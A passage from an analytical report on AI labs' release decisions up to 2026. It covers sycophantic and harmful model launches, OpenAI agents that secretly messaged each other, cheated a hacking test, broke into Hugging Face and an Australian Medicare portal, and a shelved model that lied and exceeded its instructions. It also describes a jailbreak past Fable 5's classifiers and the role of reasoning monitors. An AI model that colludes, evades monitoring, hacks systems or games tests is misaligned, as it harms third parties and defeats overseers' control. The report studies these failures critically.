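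This mechanism is sound for some kinds of safety work. If a precaution attracts good researchers, it makes a company more capable as well as safer, and competition will spread it. The race model covers precautions that slow a company down more than they speed it up. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can also drive a race to the bottom, and his essay gives no example of a named rival copying a named practice for the reason he describes.

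Safety frameworks are the best candidate for a practice that one company started and others imitated. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind the next May. The order fits Amodei's theory, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's example caused the others to follow. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before an international summit that November, which gave them another reason to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI also both ended up with an exception concerning rivals. OpenAI's appeared six months after Anthropic's, though OpenAI may not have copied it.

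Testing time is a more demanding check on the theory, because testing delays a launch. Anthropic hasn't set much of an example here. It gave the UK AI Security Institute three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI gave METR three weeks with GPT-5. OpenAI's longer period didn't start a trend, even at OpenAI. By miclchen's count, METR had two weeks with a model OpenAI released in November 2025.

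In a newer case, it is still unclear whether competitors will follow. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside safety reviewers with continuing, employee-like access to the company, and it has begun working with some. Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That shows useful influence on a government, but it doesn't show that competitors will give reviewers this access. If rivals adopted embedded evaluators unprompted, that would be stronger evidence than if they adopted frameworks, because evaluators can see what a company does between launches and are harder to satisfy with a document.

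Amodei admits that the theory has a drawback. A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Nobody can judge whether the strategy was justified without knowing how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic, and nobody knows that. His recommendations suggest that leading by example isn't enough. He now wants legislation on testing, evaluators and the pace of development, which would bind the companies that don't follow.

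## What has gone wrong when AI labs acted first and argued later?

Bard's mistakes mostly hurt Google, but other launches have hurt people outside the company responsible. Two serious failures in 2026 involved models that OpenAI was still training or testing. In almost every case, somebody had noticed a problem beforehand, and the company handled the warning badly.

### Galactica and Bing

In November 2022 Meta put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on about 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other works. It could summarise a subject, write an encyclopedia article or suggest references. It scored 68 per cent at recalling equations, compared with 49 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta knew that language models invent facts, and warned users of this on the site. Users soon got Galactica to write a confident history of bears in space, and it credited real scientists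 with papers that didn't exist. Meta took the demonstration down after three days. Nobody quantified the harm, which was probably slight, and the episode led to no new rule.

Galactica's release was premature because it was unreliable at the job Meta had built it for. ChatGPT also invented references when OpenAI released it less than two weeks later, but OpenAI hadn't offered it as a tool for scientists, and the public was much more forgiving. Whether a product is reliable enough to release depends partly on what its maker promises.

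Microsoft began letting people try its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. The chatbot could search the web and ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet made public. The previous autumn, people trying an earlier version in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot was rude. After the launch, it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened a student who had published its instructions. Microsoft found that long conversations led to such replies, and ten days after the launch the company limited each conversation to five exchanges.

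Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is hard to reconcile with the complaints from India, and testers could have held long conversations with Bing themselves. Bing's release was premature in the sense that nobody had adequately tested how it behaved, although the problem turned out to be simple to fix.

### The GPT-4o update

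On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement on the update. The company had changed how the model used people's feedback, their earlier conversations and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they made the model sycophantic. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

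The fault came from how OpenAI trains its models to behave. A model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

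Before the launch, the company's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with deliberate misuse and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talk to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", were concerned about the change in tone, and some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its tests before launch measured it.

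OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and an uneasy feeling. It relied on the results, and within days described that decision as "the wrong call". The results were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI judges its user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just used the same kind of ratings to train the model. A model that has learned to please people will do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the trial could hardly have caught this fault.

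OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. The rollout began on a Thursday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Nobody has counted how many people were harmed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. One example shows that the model could respond dangerously, but not how often it did. Still, ChatGPT had so many users that even rare failures would matter. If one in 100,000 weekly users had received an answer like that, 5,000 people would have been affected.

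The episode led to promises from OpenAI but no law. The company said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good, and would sometimes test a model with volunteers first. It also promised to announce small updates, which it hadn't done this time because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI's usual argument that it learns from real use is partly right here, since the episode taught the company how many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. But its own testers had already told it that the model's manner was off, so it didn't need 500 million users to find that out. The update was premature because OpenAI hadn't tested for a danger it already knew about. Technical sweetness had little to do with the release, since the experts who knew the model best had doubts, and OpenAI overruled them because users liked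 the update.

### Grok and photographs of real people

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its chatbot Grok into X, the social network that Musk also owns. By late December 2025 people on X could have Grok edit a photograph that somebody else had posted, and get a realistic result in seconds. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Some did the same with pictures of children.

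xAI could have seen this coming. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that Grok's video tool, on a setting called "spicy", made topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift without any request for nudity. Other companies' image tools generally refused to undress real people, so the necessary check was no mystery. xAI had chosen a looser standard and advertised it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't look at the requests behind the pictures, so its total includes pictures of both real and invented people. Even if only a tenth showed real people who hadn't agreed, Grok would have been making about 27,000 such pictures a day.

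X acted more slowly than OpenAI had, and half-heartedly at first. On 9 January 2026 it limited most image-making on the network to paying subscribers. Five days later it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters later asked Grok to edit photographs of themselves, telling it that the people shown had not consented, and it often complied.

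Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the regulator on "deeply concerning reports" of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X pointed reporters to a statement that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. That statement holds users responsible but leaves out the responsibility of the company that built the tool and decided which requests it would fulfil.

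The European Commission opened its own investigation later in January. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its inquiry on 14 October, nine months after starting it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom was also still worried that day about how X handled hate and terrorist material, a separate matter. An inquiry of this length isn't unreasonable, because a regulator has to gather evidence and hear the company's side. But the pictures were made in eleven days, so an inquiry this long can't protect the people in them.

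Britain already had some of the rules it needed. Sharing such images was an offence, and Parliament had passed a law in 2025 against making them, but the government did not bring it into force until February 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned the whole industry that companies had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Calling the release of Grok's image tool "premature" is too generous to xAI, because it implies that the company would have done better with more time, as OpenAI might have done with GPT-4o. The tool worked as its makers intended, its dangers were already public, and the law was partly in place. More months of testing would have helped only if xAI had been willing to act on the results.

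### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time. The models were running as agents, carrying out tasks on a computer step by step with little supervision. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it had never meant to release.

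Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed independent account. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the researchers found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the public had heard of only one or two agents before this account.

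This was a remarkable technical feat. The agents divided up the work and assigned each other tasks. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in the test but gave the others information, and together they got further than any of them could have alone.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software and bring back a short code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to get the codes without doing the tasks. Their written reasoning shows that they still expected to fail, because they thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained the codes. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly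 to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how the agents had obtained the codes, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, during training, and on 26 May one reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed this sort of behaviour in late May. But when the agents' activity knocked out an internal service in early July, the people running the response didn't understand what had been going on. They closed the route they knew about, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. Agents got back onto the internet by another route on 8 July.

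Representative Greg Casar takes a harsher view. In a letter to OpenAI, his office lists warnings on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, and complains that the company let its tests continue after each one. This is slightly unfair about July, when OpenAI made repairs before continuing. But it repaired the software as if the fault were an ordinary one, even though the agents were actively searching for faults.

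Two kinds of protection were missing from these tests. OpenAI had run the models without some of the safeguards that its public products carry, to find out what they could do. It later found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make this kind of break-in more than 100 times rarer. A test of dangerous abilities may have to omit those safeguards, but it can still be monitored, because monitoring doesn't stop the model from showing what it can do. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

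The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and passwords to the company's internal messaging. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The break-in began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarms went off only on 19 July. The next day OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

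In response, OpenAI paused one stage of training for the models it planned to release and kept its largest planned run of that stage on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models use tools in that stage or in testing, if they are at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the test. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The rules are sensible, but OpenAI set them itself and can change them.

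Officials mostly asked for information. In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general demanded records of this and any earlier intrusion by OpenAI's models. METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder.

METR acknowledges several limits to its investigation. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, and nearly all the records it read came from the week beginning 7 July. The earlier trouble in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR believes it has disclosed any important removals. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and says those agents were often unreliable. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote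 to OpenAI that the company may have limited the audit. METR is more appreciative, because OpenAI invited its investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Both views are reasonable. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but poor evidence of how long OpenAI could have known.

This failure did not involve a release. It happened in testing, after warning signs in training, and the premature step was restarting the tests before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. A rule that applied only when a model reached the public would not have covered it. Such a rule might have made it more likely, since hacking tests are among the checks that people want companies to run before a launch. Critics rightly complain that companies have shortened their testing, but longer tests also give a dangerous model more time to escape.

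### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get unpublished data from a different public body, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

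OpenAI wrote in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that the breach happened during "internal training and evaluation", so no customer was using the agent and it lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. In one respect the case is more worrying than the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI had told its agents to hack something and they hacked the wrong thing. This agent broke in to get data for a research task of the kind that people now give to agents every day.

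The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told the Australians that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a similar assurance, qualified with "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were also potentially compromised.

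The delay in reporting the breach was much worse than the damage. OpenAI discovered the breach only when it went back over billions of training and testing runs, and its security team had written it up by 12 August. Two weeks later the company published its long post on Hugging Face, which didn't mention Medicare. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws.

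Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. So the Australians also lost some time. But OpenAI would have telephoned someone if it had wanted a government to react quickly. Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

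OpenAI apologised on 28 September. According to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026), it also promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted its first responses "fell short". The government set up its own task force and ordered a rapid review. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

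The critics' complaint that a technology arrives before the rules for it applies just as well to internal use. OpenAI was running agents that could break into a foreign government's computers before anyone had settled whom it must tell if they did, or how soon. A law about releases would not have settled this, because again there was no release.

### How much a list of failures proves

The faults that appeared in public lasted for days or weeks, and the two inside OpenAI went on for months:

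| Case | Where it arose | Time until the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica | Public use | 3 days from launch to withdrawal |
| Bing | Public use, by a limited group | 10 days from launch to the limit on conversations |
| GPT-4o update | Public use | About 5 days from the start of the rollout to full withdrawal |
| Grok images | Public use | About 2 to 3 weeks to a partial fix |
| Hugging Face | Testing, after signs in training | 54 days from the first unauthorised internet access to OpenAI stopping the tests |
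| Medicare | Internal training or testing | 83 days from the breach to a warning |

The most likely reason is that users complain. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, whereas only OpenAI could see what its agents were doing in June. This gives some support to iterative deployment, because the public notices problems very quickly. It also suggests that keeping a powerful model private isn't always cautious. Six cases can't settle the matter, and they differ in other ways. For example, a rude chatbot is easier to notice than an agent that breaks into a server, which may leave few traces.

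A fast correction also helps more in some cases than in others. When OpenAI withdrew its update, ChatGPT stopped flattering people within about a day, although anyone who had already acted on bad advice still faced the consequences. After X restricted Grok, everyone who had saved the pictures still had them.

These cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often early release goes wrong. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and most people remember only the one it withdrew. The Hugging Face tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and at most a few per cent joined the attack. That low rate isn't very comforting, since a few per cent was enough, but it does show that we can tell little about typical behaviour from the worst cases.

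Lists of failures also depend on which companies disclose them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR could include only incidents that a company had described in enough detail, so a company that published nothing would have no incidents listed. The counts therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. OpenAI is prominent in this section for a similar reason, since it published long accounts of its mistakes with GPT-4o and Hugging Face.

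OpenAI was less open about another case. Earlier in 2026, its agents took over a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, although some employees had known for weeks. The company then promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. If outsiders had to discover even these public posts themselves, there are probably failures inside AI companies that nobody outside has heard about.

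## When have powerful AI models been held back, and by what?

Several companies have held back technology that worked, which they would not have done if people always went ahead with whatever was technically sweet. Google and Facebook kept face-search tools to themselves for years, and AI companies have delayed, restricted or shelved finished models. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw a model it had already launched. These cases are the best evidence against Oppenheimer's remark, but in most of them the restraint was short or somebody else soon supplied the same thing.

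### Face recognition

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, told a technology conference that face recognition was the only thing Google had built and then decided to stop. He feared that people could use it "in a very bad way". Facebook used face recognition to suggest which friends to tag in a photograph, but it never let people look up strangers, although it was able to. *The Technology Facebook and Google Didn't Dare Release* (2023), by the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill, describes how in 2017 a Facebook engineer wore a cap with a smartphone strapped to it that spoke the names of the people he looked at.

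Clearview AI, a New York start-up, sold the kind of face-search tool that the two giants wouldn't. A police officer uploads a picture of a face, and the tool returns other pictures of the same person with links to where they appeared. Hill revealed the company to the public in *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (2020). Clearview had copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, and it said that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its tool in the previous year.

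The restraint therefore lasted about eight years, much longer than any AI company has managed since. Google and Facebook gave up little by holding back, because neither needed a face-search business. Facebook also had legal reasons to be careful. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get people's consent before collecting face prints, and Facebook eventually paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its photo tagging.

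Google and Facebook held back the product but published their methods, Facebook in a 2014 paper and Google in a 2015 paper. Within months of Google's paper, outside programmers had written a free version of its method. After that, anyone willing to copy the photographs could build the tool. Clearview did, and the police were already using it when the public argument began. In 2022 the company settled a case under the same Illinois law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States, though it could still sell to the police.

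### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with nothing to sell, announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs by predicting one word after another. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. Releasing a model in steps while watching for harm is called a staged release.

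Others published similar models before OpenAI had finished releasing its own. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

OpenAI and outside partners studied the effects in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Readers in a survey by Cornell researchers gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. But OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

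That could mean that the staged release worked, or that there had been little to fear. The survey makes the second explanation more likely. The version OpenAI published in August scored 6.72, nearly as high as the full model, so anyone who wanted to mass-produce convincing lies had a suitable tool by then, and apparently few people used it that way. Many researchers complained at the time that OpenAI was seeking publicity and that they couldn't check its results. OpenAI lost some goodwill over the nine months but no revenue. It kept its next model, GPT-3, private and sold access to it, so holding back suited its business well.

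### Mythos

Anthropic had better reasons for caution in the spring of 2026, when its Mythos model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company thought no existing safeguards would be enough. Only a handful of organisations could use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave them access through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that defenders could find flaws before attackers did. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues by June, including 6,202 of high or critical severity.

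While OpenAI mostly watched for harm during the GPT-2 delay, Anthropic's delay gave people time to repair flaws before a public model could help anyone exploit them. But less than three months after saying that the model was too disruptive for the public, Anthropic released a version of it to everyone. That was little time to repair thousands of serious flaws, many of them in software that other people maintain.

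Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5, on 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on Fable's safeguards. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

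OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 while Mythos was restricted, but at the start of September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). This may be an example of the race to the top that Amodei hopes for. OpenAI's safety framework had included a critical threshold for years, though, so the company might have limited access anyway.

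### The order to withdraw Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Stan (2026) thinks this was the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline (*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

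The legal basis was export control, the power to require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. American law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which probably explains the order's wording. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

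Export controls let the government act immediately, but they are poorly suited to dealing with a faulty safeguard. On its face, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while stopping a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from working to repair the safeguard.

#### The disputed bypass

The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The directive itself gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

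How serious Amazon's trick was depends on what it unlocked. The safeguards are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that monitor each conversation and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, as a safety margin. A "jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards, may unlock only requests within that margin, one harmful task or, at worst, a whole range of harmful tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places Amazon's trick in the mildest group and maintains that nobody had found a jailbreak of the worst kind.

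#### The two cases

Anthropic's best evidence came from testing other models on the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took nothing away from attackers. Anthropic also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks isn't possible at present, so a government that recalled a model over one narrow jailbreak would have to stop every company from launching anything. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

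Anthropic was defending its own product, of course, and it ran the tests. But anyone with access to the other models could repeat them.

Officials said less in public. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and that Fable would return as soon as possible. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure the model had "alignment" with US interests.

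A stronger argument for the order than either of those is that Fable 5 was Mythos with safeguards added, and Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous for the public that spring. If Amazon's staff could get past the safeguards so soon, somebody else might find a more dangerous way around them. The government couldn't know at first that the bypass was minor. Switching the model off was also reversible, unlike an attack on a power grid.

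That argument supports a halt of a few days while somebody checked the claim. It doesn't explain why the government left its evidence out of the letter. With it, Anthropic could have started testing the claim that evening. The argument also doesn't explain the ban on Mythos 5, which only vetted defenders had and which was meant to have fewer safeguards to bypass.

#### The return

Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

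Anthropic made a technical change and several promises. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, at the price of refusing more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, and to their safeguards, before release
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
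- set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- work with other companies on a voluntary industry standard.

Customers lost the model for nearly three weeks and got back one that refused them more often. Rivals sold their models throughout.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure, capability. Such a scale wouldn't have settled the June dispute by itself, but both sides would have known which tests to run.

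### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, a pace that Gangwar (2026) calls "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them.

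The decision came three days after OpenAI disclosed more trouble with its agents. Over the summer, some had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours, the second such pause in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

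Shelving the model had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news broke the day before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He rejects the idea that the decision was a stunt to excite investors, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

But OpenAI gave up less than the word "scrapped" suggests. It said it would keep the same base model and build later versions of GPT-6 on it. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, which proved more accurate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. That was about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout,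 although the UK AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation.

A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to act. It deserves credit for acting before customers complained, which it hadn't done with the GPT-4o update. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and that put only other people at risk. Mythos, which could have sold very well to software developers, was closer to that.

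### The cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld knowledge their researchers had gained while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), they announced that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have set no date for publishing them.

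Anthropic had published such results before. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, explained how Mythos had helped researchers weaken a new digital signature scheme and attack a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on some "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had first shown that work to outside cryptographers and the government. The company seems to publish results that can't yet hurt anyone and withhold those that might affect cryptography people rely on now.

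The secrecy had a drawback. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The same day, it said in a joint statement with two other government offices that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Both messages can be true. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit yet could therefore still expose messages sent today.

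Without details, the public could not judge this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote an official saying that "people don't need to hoard food".

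The plan has the same weak point as Szilard's 1939 pact, which failed because another laboratory could measure the same neutrons. Two companies have now found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could, and they admit in the statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". By announcing the weaknesses, they have also let everyone else know that there is something to find. Secrecy can therefore only delay discovery by others. The companies plan to use that time to move their own systems to the new standards, and have brought the move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

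They are continuing the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### Was any of this a decision not to build?

In every case the capability existed before anyone held it back. Facebook's engineer was already wearing the cap. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 and GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos for their own work while the public couldn't. These cases therefore support Oppenheimer's remark about building, but they contradict the idea that a company will always release whatever it has built.

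OpenAI's training pauses come closest to an exception, since the company was not making its next model during them. But it paused because of what its existing agents had done, and it intended to resume training.

Companies sometimes agreed in principle that they might hold something back before they had to decide about a particular model. In its charter of April 2018, ten months before GPT-2, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. By the time of Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, the companies that made them also had safety frameworks.

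Decisions not to build a model would be hard to find even if they were common, because when a laboratory drops an idea at the planning stage, there is no model for it to announce or for journalists to cover.

### One firm, several firms or a government

| Case | Who held it back | For how long | What others did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Google and Facebook, separately | About 8 years | Clearview built it and sold it to the police |
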